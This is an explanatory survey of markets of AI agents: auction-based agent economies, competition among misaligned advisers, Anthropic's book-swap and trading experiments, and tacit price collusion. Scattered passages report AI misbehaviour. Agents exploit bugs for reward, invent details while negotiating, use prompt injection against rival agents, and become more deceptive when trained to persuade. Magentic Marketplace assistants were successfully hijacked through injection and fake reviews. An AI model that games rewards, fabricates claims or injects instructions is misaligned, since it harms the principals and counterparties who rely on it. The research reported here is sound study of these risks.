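On MATH, the average economy did worse than a single agent. Only the best run did better, and the single agent's 51.9% was an official published score, not a result from the same experiment. A designer could keep only the best economy, but a fair comparison would then give the single agent as many attempts. The economy still improved a great deal from its starting score of 15.9%, when its planners, executors and verifiers could each write only short outputs.

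In chip design, the score was energy use multiplied by running time, with lower being better. The economy averaged 39.3 across 24 designs, compared with 80.2 for a specialised optimisation program. But a single agent using the same language model scored 43.1, so most of the improvement probably came from the model rather than the market.

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy to see which ones mattered. On the finance questions, average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without auctions, 33.5% without copying successful agents, and 26.0% without correcting failed ones. Copying and correcting agents therefore contributed much more than the auctions. On MATH, raising the rent tenfold lowered the average only from 43.9% to 41.8%, but the best run fell from 57.0% to 47.0%. The best run seems to be a poor guide to how well the economy usually works.

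Another test added an agent that had all four finance tools, while each of the others had only one. This generalist multiplied briefly but then fell back to a single copy, and the specialists kept growing in number. This is some evidence that broad abilities do not automatically lead to a monopoly, at least when all agents run on the same model.

The economies were small, with 10 to 17 agents, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work. The team was still planning to compare an economy with a single model given the same computing budget.

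### Too much competition and too little

In the Economy of Minds, agents don't choose their own bids, so they cannot adjust them to make more profit. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues let agents choose their bids in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (October 2026). The language models again stayed fixed, but each agent had a small neural network that learned how much a step was worth and how far below that value to bid.

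They argue that exact duplicates would not survive in a real market. If B and its duplicate both bid 10 for a step worth 10, the winner makes no profit, so B's owner would have no reason to join, let alone supply a duplicate.

With no competition at all, the market fails for a different reason. If B is the only agent that can take the last step, it can bid almost nothing. A then earns too little to cover its computing costs and leaves. Gemp and colleagues observed this in a simulated translation market with a reward of $1 for delivering a text in the right language. Translating from French to English cost $0.02 through Spanish and $0.50 directly. With only one agent for each pair of languages, the market collapsed under both payment rules that conserved money. Under the rule that didn't conserve money, the platform had to contribute as much as $0.88 to a single sale.

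Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored the cheap route. Suppose a step is worth 10 to B and 8 to its closest rival. In a first-price auction, B can bid 8.1, keep 1.9 and still pass most of the value back to A. Gemp and colleagues tested four bidding algorithms. Only two kept the market stable with two agents per language pair, but all four did with four agents per pair.

The next experiments used real language-model tasks. In the News Market, agents searched four separate databases about fictional company scandals, and a sales agent combined what they found into an answer. HotpotQA required combining facts from two of ten paragraphs, and only one fact-finding agent could see each paragraph. The baseline was a single agent that planned its own searches, using either the same small model as the market or a larger one. In the table, mirror descent is an algorithm that lowers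 an agent's bids after a win and raises them after a loss, and PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

| System | News Market success | Cost per task | HotpotQA success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Single agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
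| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053¢ | 58.0% | 0.292¢ |

On the News Market, the better version of the market came close to the larger model at about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it only matched the single agent running on the same model, at about eight times the cost. With PPO, the market did worse than that single agent on both tasks. PPO compared each profit with its recent average. When competition reduced profits, even a successful higher bid looked like a mistake, so agents bid too little.

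The market was also only partly decentralised. At every step, a central language model, the assessor, scored how useful each agent would be, and the agents based their bids on these scores. In the News Market, its instructions were to give the sales agent 0 or 1 out of 10 until the necessary facts were available. Some of the coordination therefore came from the assessor, which also accounted for most of the market's cost on HotpotQA.

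The third task used competition mathematics problems and a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Agents bid to write, check, improve or submit a solution, so work continued only when an agent valued it above submitting the current answer. The agents solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 rounds of improvement. A central controller that decided when to stop solved 72.6% with 0.24 rounds, and a system that always made two improvements solved 71.8%. The agents used PPO for bidding on this task, so no single bidding algorithm was the right choice for every task.

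### Wrong rewards and outside owners

Chang and colleagues prove that a market can align profit-seeking agents with a designer's reward, and the experiments show that real agents can partly achieve this. But the payments pass back whatever reward the designer chose, even if it is mistaken.

Suppose a designer pays 10 for any report that passes an automatic check, and the check passes invented reports as well as researched ones. Research costs 4 and writing costs 1. A chain of agents that does the research can make a total profit of at most 5, while an agent that invents the report can make 9. The inventor can therefore outbid the researchers at the first step. Assigning credit more accurately would not help, because the inventor does earn the reward, and at lower cost. Agents in Baum and Durdanovic's system similarly collected money by exploiting bugs. Most tasks in these studies have answers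 or costs that a program can check, so they are a weak test of this problem.

The experiments also leave out agents with outside owners. The researchers controlled every agent, and in the Economy of Minds they could copy the successful ones and delete the bankrupt ones. An outside owner could refuse to let anyone copy its agent, or keep a failing agent going with outside money, which is one of the things that ended cooperation in the Hayek machine.

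Owners could also collude. Qi and colleagues note that payments between colluding agents cancel out, so bankruptcy does not remove a group that at least breaks even in its dealings with outsiders. Gemp and colleagues assume that each agent considers only its profit from the current step, and leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work.

Even a single agent can serve its owner at the task's expense. Suppose two agents offer to find evidence for an answer, and their contributions are worth 6 and 5 to the task. A company pays the second agent's owner 2 whenever the answer mentions its product. The second agent can now bid up to 7 and beat the first, so the task gets a contribution worth 5 instead of 6, even though both agents bid exactly what winning is worth to their owners.

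## Does competition between misaligned agents help the user?

In the last example, a company paid one agent's owner to get its product mentioned. A user who suspects this can ask a second agent whose owner takes money from a different company. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) work out when this kind of competition protects the user. In their model, the user can do almost as well as with one perfectly aligned agent, even though none of the agents shares the user's goals.

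### The convex-hull condition

The user has to choose an action, a, and the best choice depends on some fact, y, that the agents know more about. The user's utility is u(a, y) and agent i's is U<sub>i</sub>(a, y), both on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's utility doesn't depend on whose advice led to the user's action, just as a drug company profits from a prescription for its drug no matter who recommended it.

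The condition is that some weighted average of the agents' utilities stays close to the user's. The weights w<sub>i</sub> cannot be negative and add up to 1, and for every action and every fact

|Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here c is any constant and ε is the largest error. The convex hull of the agents' utilities is the set of all such weighted averages, so the user's utility must lie within ε of this hull, apart from the constant c.

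For example, a user buying a laptop cares equally about a low price and quality. One seller's agent gives a low price a weight of 80%, and another's gives quality a weight of 70%.

| Laptop | Cheapness | Quality | User | Price agent | Quality agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Premium | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Mid-range | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

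The user likes the mid-range laptop best, and each agent prefers a different one. But for every laptop, the user's utility equals 40% of the price agent's utility plus 60% of the quality agent's, so ε is zero.

Collina and colleagues suggest two reasons why real markets might meet the condition. First, commercial biases can cancel out. If every drug company sponsors a medical agent whose objective combines good treatment with a bias towards the company's own drug, the average objective favours no drug in particular. Second, developers may all try to give their agents the user's utility but make random errors. For this second case, the paper's formula requires 415 independently trained agents to get ε down to 0.1 with 95% confidence when there are ten actions and ten possible facts, though fewer might be enough if the weights are well chosen.

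### Why rivals end up giving good advice

In the simplest game, each provider first commits to how its agent will behave in any conversation, for instance by releasing a model with fixed weights. The user then works out which agent would bring the best results on average, talks only to that one, and acts.

Suppose the three laptops are hidden among a hundred worthless ones, and only the agents can tell them apart. If each agent recommends its own favourite, the user gets 0.55 from either. If the user picks the price agent and buys the basic laptop, the quality agent gets only 0.37. The quality agent can do better by recommending the mid-range laptop, because the user will then switch to it and both will get 0.70. The price agent would like the user to go back to the basic laptop, but has no way to make that attractive.

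When the choice changes from the basic to the mid-range laptop, the price agent loses 0.12 and the quality agent gains 0.33. Weighted at 40% and 60%, these changes add up to the user's gain of 0.15. So whenever a change would help the user, at least one agent would gain by offering it, even if nobody knows the weights.

The general proof has the same structure. Let E be the average outcome in equilibrium, D the outcome if some agent switches to the advice that is best for the user, and M the weighted average of the agents' utilities. Then

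u(D) − ε ≤ M(D) + c ≤ M(E) + c ≤ u(E) + ε

The middle step holds because, in equilibrium, no agent gains by switching. The outer steps each use the convex-hull condition once, so the user loses at most 2ε.

### Three games and their guarantees

In the table, V is what the user would get from one perfectly aligned agent, and OPT is what they would get if they knew everything the agents know.

| What the user does | Further assumption | User gets at least |
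|---|---|---|
| Picks the best single agent | None | V − 2ε |
| Consults all the agents and responds optimally | An aligned agent could lead the user to the best action | OPT − 2ε |
| Consults all, reports beliefs honestly and chooses with some randomness | The user's information and the agents' information overlap enough | OPT − 2ε − estimation error − ln(number of actions)/λ |

The proof requires D to be the same whichever agent switches. This is always true when the user talks to only one agent. When the user consults all the agents, the other agents' messages could also affect the decision, unless the agent that switches has already shown the user which action is best.

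In the third game, the user mostly chooses actions that look good but sometimes picks worse ones, and a higher λ means fewer such mistakes. With ten actions and a λ of 50, these mistakes lower the user's payoff by at most 0.05. But the estimation error shrinks very slowly as the number of rounds grows. By the published formula, it would take about 10<sup>30</sup> rounds of conversation to bring the sum of the last two terms below 0.15, so this guarantee is of little use for conversations of normal length.

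In all three games, the user must know how likely each fact is and how every agent behaves, and must draw the right conclusions from what the agents say. In the first game, a trial period could replace some of this knowledge. The providers must also reach an equilibrium, and Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that even finding one provider's best reply to the others is computationally hard in general. Agents that keep changing after release would need a different model, because their providers have not committed to how the agents will behave.

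### Why a mixture of advisers is not enough

The convex-hull condition does not help the user if the agents ignore one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one, and nothing for an acquittal. A defence lawyer gets 2 for acquitting an innocent defendant, 1 for acquitting a guilty one, and nothing for a conviction. The judge's utility is the sum of theirs, so after rescaling the utilities, the condition holds exactly.

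Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor plans as if there were no defence lawyer, the prosecutor has no reason to reveal anything, because the judge would convict everyone without advice. The defence lawyer then declares all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent, which leaves the judge just willing to acquit those declared innocent. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone. A prosecutor who took the defence lawyer into account would reveal the truth, because this would double the prosecutor's average payoff from 2/3 to 4/3. It would also raise the judge's to the maximum of 2.

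A user with only one misaligned adviser may gain nothing from its advice. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an adviser who wants the user to answer yes to as many yes-or-no questions as possible. When the adviser does what is best for itself, the user gets at most 1.5 times as many answers right as without advice, and no more if the answers are independent. For example, if a claim has a 30% chance of being true, the adviser says yes whenever it is true and 3/7 of the time when it is false. A yes is then right half the time, so the user goes along with it. Overall, the user is right 70% of the time, the same as if they always answered no.

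There is also some evidence from people. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, by Wu and Ye, reports a laboratory experiment in which two competing advisers together revealed more information than a single adviser did.

### Testing the condition and the game

Collina and colleagues first tested whether mixtures of language models match a user better than any single model. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, the user was simulated by GPT-4.1 mini, instructed to judge 1,000 scenarios as an ordinary person would. The agents were 100 versions of the same model with reworded instructions. For MovieLens, a database of film ratings, the user's utility was the average human rating of each film, and the agents were again language models with 100 different prompts.

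| Test | Cut in squared error, best non-negative weights | Cut in squared error, weights adding up to 1 | Agents with non-zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 52% | 52% | about 18 of 100 |
| MovieLens | 75% | 71% | about 26 of 100 |

The cuts are relative to the best single agent, and the last column refers to the best non-negative weights. Simple averaging did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single agent. MovieLens is the stronger test because its target came from people. In the ETHICS test, any bias in GPT-4.1 mini affected the user and the agents alike, so it could not show up as an error. Both tests measured average error, whereas ε in the theorem is the largest error across all actions and facts.

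They then simulated the game in which the user picks one agent, with up to six agents. Each agent began with the advice that suited it best. The others took turns making offers that were better for both themselves and the user, until no such offers were left.

One of their invented examples has three situations, each with an action that is best for the user and worth 0.92. A compromise is worth 0.78 to the user and 0.70 to every agent. Three of the agents each get 0.95 from the user's best action in their own situation, but only 0.10 from it in the other two. If the situations are equally likely, the offers can go like this:

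- The first agent recommends the best action in its own situation and the compromise elsewhere. The user averages 0.83.
- The second adds the best action in its own situation, which takes the user to 0.87 and raises its own average from 0.50 to 0.58.
- The third offers the best action everywhere. The user gets 0.92, and the third agent's average rises from 0.30 to 0.38.

No weighted average of these agents ranks the user's best action above the compromise in all three situations. The convex-hull condition is therefore sufficient for a good result but not necessary.

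Across the simulations, the user never got less than OPT − 2ε, with ε measured only over outcomes that could occur in equilibrium and the user's best actions. Some results fell exactly on this bound, but most were better. Adding a second agent usually improved the user's result substantially. The games were very small, so they don't show how real providers would behave.

### Biases that every agent shares

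Each laptop might also come in a version with hidden advertising software, which lowers its value to the user by 0.1. Both agents take this loss into account, but their sellers earn a commission worth 0.2, so each agent comes out 0.1 ahead. If both recommend the mid-range laptop with the software, the user gets 0.6 instead of 0.7. Neither agent can win the user over with a better offer without ending up worse off, so this is an equilibrium. Every mixture of the agents includes the full commission. The constant c can only split the difference between laptops with and without the software, which leaves ε at 0.1 and allows a loss of up to 0.2.

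Combining agents removes a bias only if some of them have the opposite bias. In *CoEval* (2026), some language models on a grading panel favoured long answers and others favoured short ones. The correlation between answer length and score had an average absolute value of 0.153 for individual models, but was 0.010 for the panel. Factual errors often don't cancel in this way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

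Some users are also harder to match than others. A follow-up paper by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of demographic groups. Adding models improved the fit, but among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match.

### Information that only one agent has

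The original proof assumes that all the agents have the same information, because every agent in the mixture must be able to make the same change to its advice. If only one of them knows that a laptop's battery is faulty, the others cannot switch to advice that mentions it. In the follow-up, Collina and colleagues therefore compare the user's result with what an aligned agent could achieve using only the information that all these agents share, so the user may never hear about the battery.

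But the mixture doesn't have to include every agent in the market. If several agents know about the battery and some mixture of them matches the user, the guarantee covers the battery too, even if the other agents don't know about it.

### Collusion and public models

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) found that competition can increase or reduce the information advisers reveal, depending on what each is able to disclose. An equilibrium rules out only gains that an agent could make on its own, so agents could still gain by coordinating. The convex-hull condition gives some protection against this. If the match is exact and there is one user, the weighted average of the agents' gains equals the user's gain, so the agents in the mixture cannot all profit from a plan that hurts the user unless they can make side payments. With several users, they could also trade favours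 across users.

The follow-up has an example with two users. One provider gets 1/3 if the first user makes the right choice and 2/3 if the second stays uninformed. For the other provider, the two users' roles are swapped. A public model that treats both users the same has to inform both or neither. Each provider gets 1/3 from informing both and 2/3 from informing neither, so it is an equilibrium for both providers to release useless models.

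If the providers can personalise their agents, the first provider informs the first user and the second provider informs the second user, and neither can stop the other. Both users get good advice, but each provider's payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The guarantee applies only to users, so it doesn't show that total welfare rises.

### Users who choose badly

Competition helps only if users can tell which agent serves them best. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. If flattery wins users, every provider has a reason to flatter them, and if all the agents do so, any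 mixture of them will have the same bias.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. One model's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, and the other's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. People comparing product descriptions preferred those of a trained model 56% of the time.

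These results don't contradict the theorem, because the audiences saw only the messages and could not check how often each model misled them. The third game doesn't cover such audiences either, because its user sometimes picks a worse action at random but still draws the right conclusions from everything the agents say. Collina and colleagues acknowledge this limit and name protocols that require less of users as a priority for future work.

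## What is lost when agents represent people and facts imperfectly?

An agent loyal only to its user can still serve that user badly if its preference representation, the information it has about what the user wants, is incomplete or wrong. In the earlier example of this delegation gap, one agent's misreading hurt only the buyer. If both agents misread their users, a voluntary swap can leave both users worse off.

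Suppose Maya owns a history book and Leo owns a novel. Each prefers their own book, but both agents have the order backwards.

| | Value of own book | Value of the other's book | Change from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, according to her agent | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Maya, in fact | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Leo, according to his agent | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Leo, in fact | 8 | 5 | −3 |

The agents swap the books. The market's records show a gain of 6, but real welfare has fallen by 6. An incentive-compatible mechanism would not have prevented this, because both agents would honestly report the wrong values. More skilful agents would only find more such swaps.

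Errors that average out to zero can also do damage. Suppose there are 100 possible swaps, each of which would leave both people worse off by 1, and each agent is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its principal's gain by 2. A swap goes ahead only if both agents overestimate, which happens in about 25 cases. The agents then record a total gain of 50, but the 50 people involved have lost a total of 50. The errors cancel across all 200 estimates but not across the completed swaps, because agents agree only to swaps they overestimate.

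### Trading books after a five-minute chat

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well agents represent people in a small real market. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they like to read. Each employee's agent, running on Claude, then pitched the book on a trading floor and haggled for another. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check what each agent had understood.

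The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent choosing between two books would still get its principal's preference wrong about two times in five.

Chen and colleagues report that 201 participants ended up with an average score of 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise representation of their preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall, or about 0.29 of the missing 0.34. Everything else, including bad bargaining, accounted for only about 0.05.

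On the trading floor, other agents could not fill in what was missing, because none of them knew which books a participant liked. In the News Market described earlier, by contrast, agents that could each search only one database were able to combine what they found.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Agents told to be tough did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book so that everyone would get one. A concession like this can raise total welfare while leaving the principal worse off, but an agent with the wrong rankings can't tell how much it is giving up.

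Because the researchers had each person's own ranking, they could distinguish bad representation from bad trading. The loss may differ in size in other markets. All the participants worked for one AI company, and an agent with access to years of someone's purchases might represent them better than one that had talked to them for five minutes.

### Better models got better prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) earlier compared agents running on different models. For a week, 69 employees in San Francisco had agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then traded without consulting anyone.

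Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The four versions produced 782 deals in total, but people exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus versions, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

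| Outcome | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price a seller received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price a buyer paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 against 4.06 |

The price differences were about a fifth of the median price of $12, but some were much larger. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

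Because the models were assigned at random, these results are good evidence that the model mattered. Anthropic notes that the results may overstate the effect on prices if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction.

The price differences don't affect total welfare, but the two extra deals might. Those deals may have created new gains from trade, or Opus agents may have bought items that Haiku agents would otherwise have bought.

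Anthropic's main worry is that people with weaker agents might not realise they are losing out. The survey showed participants their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. This split is consistent with no preference, but a survey of so few people would usually have missed even a real 60–40 preference for Opus. The fairness ratings suggest that people don't notice a few dollars' difference, but they might notice a larger one.

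The agents also lacked facts about the people they represented. One bought a man a snowboard he already owned. It had guessed his taste correctly, but a second identical board is worth much less than the first. Another agent, negotiating over a day out with an employee's dog, claimed to have been busy moving house. This was apparently one of several details the agents made up.

Project Deal has no figure comparable to Project Swap's 0.89, so it can't show how much of the possible gain the agents missed. Anthropic also notes that the participants were volunteers and the market was not especially competitive.

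### When agents misjudge what is on offer

An agent that understands its principal can still choose badly if it doesn't learn enough about the alternatives. Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft studied this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which assistants shop for customers and other agents represent businesses. For example, if a customer wants a restaurant with empanadas and outdoor seating, the assistant searches the market, asks restaurants about their menus and makes a booking. Welfare in these experiments is the value of the purchase to the customer minus the price, so it leaves out the businesses' profits.

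With high-quality search results, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to the highest possible welfare, well ahead of open-source models. Newer models have since replaced both. Welfare fell when the search results were worse and, for almost every model, when the number of results rose from 3 to 100. The assistants explored too little, contacting only a few businesses. For example, if 3 of the 100 businesses suit the customer, an assistant that contacts five at random will miss all three about 86% of the time.

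Assistants also accepted the first offer they received 80% to 100% of the time. Suppose three businesses send offers worth 5, 7 and 9 to the customer, in random order. An assistant that compares them gets 9, while one that takes the first gets 7 on average. The effect on businesses may be worse, because *Magentic Marketplace* reports a 10 to 30 times advantage for responding quickly over offering better quality. That gives businesses a strong reason to spend money on speed instead of improving what they sell.

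The team also tried to mislead the assistants with fake reviews, fake awards and prompt injection (instructions planted in text that an agent will read). Some frontier models resisted every attempt, but others sent all their payments to the attackers. Agents may also use prompt injection on each other. 凤凰网 reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, on matters such as employment and rental contracts. In one, an agent used prompt injection to try to get confidential information from the other side.

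An agent could avoid some mistakes by checking with its principal, though every question takes time the agent was supposed to save. Anthropic is reportedly considering how often agents should consult their users during a negotiation and how suspicious they should be of the other side. It has also explored having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

### Agents can help people express more

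People don't report their own preferences perfectly either. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 online workers to rank 50 short paid tasks. The workers tended to sort their favourites and leave most of the others in their initial random order. MBA students ranking 31 projects for a semester-long course also left much of the list unsorted, even though they had days to think.

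The workers also wrote a short description of the tasks they liked and disliked, and a language model turned this into a utility for each task. These utilities are based on lotteries, so if the best task has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0, a task with a utility of 0.4 is as good as a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst. The model can use the same description to value tasks the worker has never seen.

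Utilities show how strongly people prefer one option to another, which rankings leave out. Suppose three people divide tasks A, B and C, one each, and all rank A first and C last. The first person's utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0, while the other two have 1, 0.1 and 0. Their rankings are identical, so a fair lottery based on rankings gives everyone an equal chance of each task, for a total expected utility of about 1.37. If the organiser knows the utilities, the first person can take B while the other two toss a coin for A. The total rises to 1.9, and all three expect to do better than in the lottery.

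The Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism finds arrangements like this one by giving everyone the same amount of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each task. In the example, everyone could have 1 to spend, and being sure of getting A could cost 2, B 1 and C nothing. The first person buys B, and each of the others buys a 50% chance of A.

Rusak and colleagues used the language model's utilities in this mechanism and compared it with two simpler mechanisms. In random serial dictatorship, people take turns in random order, and each gets the remaining task they ranked highest. In an application game, each person applies for a single task and gets nothing if someone else wins the draw for it.

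The researchers simulated all three mechanisms in markets of 50 people. Two days later, 704 of the workers came back and chose among the tasks they would have received, without knowing which mechanism had produced each result. When few people in a market wanted the same tasks, workers tended to choose the result of the application game. When competition was heavy, they favoured the results of the other two mechanisms.

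This suggests that a short description and a language model can do about as well as a person's own ranking of 50 tasks, but it is weaker evidence that they do better. In the simulations, the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism achieved much higher welfare in congested markets, but the researchers measured welfare with the same utilities they had used to assign the tasks.

The benefit of knowing utilities also depends on the mechanism. In *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice*, Eraslan, Fox and He (2026) used data on 898 students and 11 schools in Seattle. They estimated that using utilities could raise average welfare by 0.053 compared with a mechanism that uses only rankings, on a scale where moving a student from their worst school to their best is a gain of 1. But in the best results they found for a market with artificial money and equal budgets, the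 gain was only 0.002.

### What a bid cannot express

Even an agent that knows exactly what its principal wants has to express it in a form that the market accepts. Aldridge (2026) argues in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that the main constraint on market design has shifted from how rational traders were to speed, then to control over the order of transactions, and most recently to how much participants can report.

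If a market accepts only a separate price for each good, an agent can't say that two goods are worth more together. Suppose its principal would pay 100 for a flight and a hotel room together, but has no use for either alone. If the agent bids 60 for the flight and 40 for the room, it may win only the flight and waste up to 60, a risk economists call the exposure problem. The agent can avoid this risk by not bidding, but then it doesn't get the trip.

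Sellers can face it too. Suppose a power plant costs 60 to start and 1 for each unit it produces, and ten buyers would each pay 8 for a unit. Selling ten units brings in 80 and costs 70, for a profit of 10. But if the plant sells one unit at a time and finds only six buyers, it earns 48, spends 66 and loses 18.

*Avoidable Costs and Market Design* (Goeree, Lindsay and Del Pozo, 2026) tested a solution in a laboratory experiment. Traders could submit schedules of bids for different quantities, so the plant could ask for at least 70 for ten units and refuse to sell fewer. Markets with schedules were substantially more efficient than ordinary double auctions and better at preventing sellers' losses. These markets did best when traders could revise their schedules continuously.

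A market's bidding language is the kinds of bids it accepts. In one common language, an agent lists combinations of goods with a price for each and can win only one combination. Such a list can describe any preferences, but it may be very long. An agent that values ten unrelated items at 1 each would need 1,023 bids, one for each combination. If the market allows an agent to win several of its bids at once, ten bids are enough, but then the agent can't express that it wants either of two items but not both.

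No bidding language can keep every report short, because each extra item doubles the number of combinations. If an agent's values for the combinations are unrelated, a full report needs a separate number for each one. Real preferences usually follow patterns that can be described much more briefly, as the workers did when they described their favourite tasks. But a short description won't mention every combination, so the agent or the market has to guess the missing values and may guess wrong.

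### What agents cannot compute

Agents can also have the right information but fail to work out what it implies. The no-trade theorem shows that perfectly rational agents who start with the same beliefs would not trade solely because they then received different private information.

To see why, suppose two agents are considering a bet. Accepting makes sense for each agent only if that agent gains on average across all the situations in which both would accept. But whatever one agent wins, the other loses, so they can't both gain on average, and rational agents won't make the bet.

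This doesn't rule out trades that benefit both principals. The theorem also assumes that agents can work out everything an offer reveals about the other side's information. Language models often failed at this kind of reasoning in the hardest of Galanis's prediction markets.

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, give agents the same beliefs but limit their computing power. Two agents play a simple game repeatedly, and each commits in advance to a sequence of actions that eventually cycles. Agents with more computing power have longer cycles. Each agent is scored by its average payoff over the long run.

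One such game is matching pennies, in which each agent chooses heads or tails. The first wins if their choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each repeats a pattern of two choices, and the second alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. The first can win every round by using the same pattern. The second would then do better to start with tails, and the first would want to change its pattern too. There is no equilibrium, because one of them always has a reason to switch.

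If the first agent's pattern has length two and the second's has length three, each action in one pattern is paired with each action in the other once every six rounds. An agent can then exploit its rival only if the rival plays one side more often than the other. The first agent can avoid being exploited by playing heads half the time. The second can't split three actions evenly between heads and tails, but the imbalance becomes negligible as patterns get longer.

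Li and Deng study two agents whose computing power keeps growing and is almost equal. They prove that the agents can reach an equilibrium in every two-player game with finitely many actions if their power always differs slightly, but that some games have no equilibrium if it is exactly equal. When agents can also pretend to be weaker than they are, matching pennies never has an equilibrium, even if their power differs. This is because the stronger agent can always shorten its pattern of play to match its rival's and win every round, and the rival would then want to change.

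Li and Deng call this continual adjustment "trade", but no goods change hands in their model, so it doesn't predict how much AI agents will buy and sell. The agents also can't learn from each other's moves. The result is most relevant where an agent needs to be unpredictable, for example when it splits up a large order so that others can't anticipate its next purchase. The result doesn't cause problems in games that have an equilibrium in which each agent repeats one action, as when the two self-driving cars both take the motorway.

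## When do pricing agents collude instead of competing?

Sellers' agents often face the same rivals repeatedly, which can let them collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level without any explicit agreement. The agents may be faithful to their principals, who want more profit, but customers pay higher prices as a result.

In Bertrand competition, economists' standard model of price-setting, two sellers of the same item set their prices once, at the same time. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Suppose the item costs each seller 4 to make, and five buyers value it at 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5. A monopolist would charge 8, sell three items and earn 12. If both sellers charge 8, they earn 6 each on average, but either could charge 7.99 and earn almost 12. Sellers have the same incentive to undercut each other at any price above 4, so the equilibrium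 price is 4.

| Price | Items sold | Buyers' gains | Sellers' gains | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (competition) | 5 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 8 (collusion) | 3 | 3 | 12 | 15 |

Collusion costs the buyers 15, of which 12 goes to the sellers. The other 3 is lost because the buyers with values of 6 and 5 no longer buy, so total welfare falls by 3.

### The threat of a price war

Suppose n equal sellers meet in every round, with no known end. Each charges the monopoly price as long as everyone else has done so. If anyone charges less, they all price at cost from then on. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy.

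Let π be the monopoly profit per round. The discount factor, δ, is what a profit of 1 in the next round is worth now, so patient sellers have a δ close to 1. A seller that keeps to the high price earns

(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

A seller that slightly undercuts the others earns almost π once and nothing afterwards. The threat therefore works if π/(n(1 − δ)) is at least π, which means

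δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, five need 0.8 and eight need 0.875. The threat to price at cost is credible because once every seller does so, none gains by raising its price alone.

The condition assumes that sellers notice a price cut at once. If they take k rounds to notice, the seller that cut its price collects the full monopoly profit for k rounds, and the condition becomes δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ 1 − 1/n. With two sellers and a δ of 0.9, the threat works only if they notice within six rounds.

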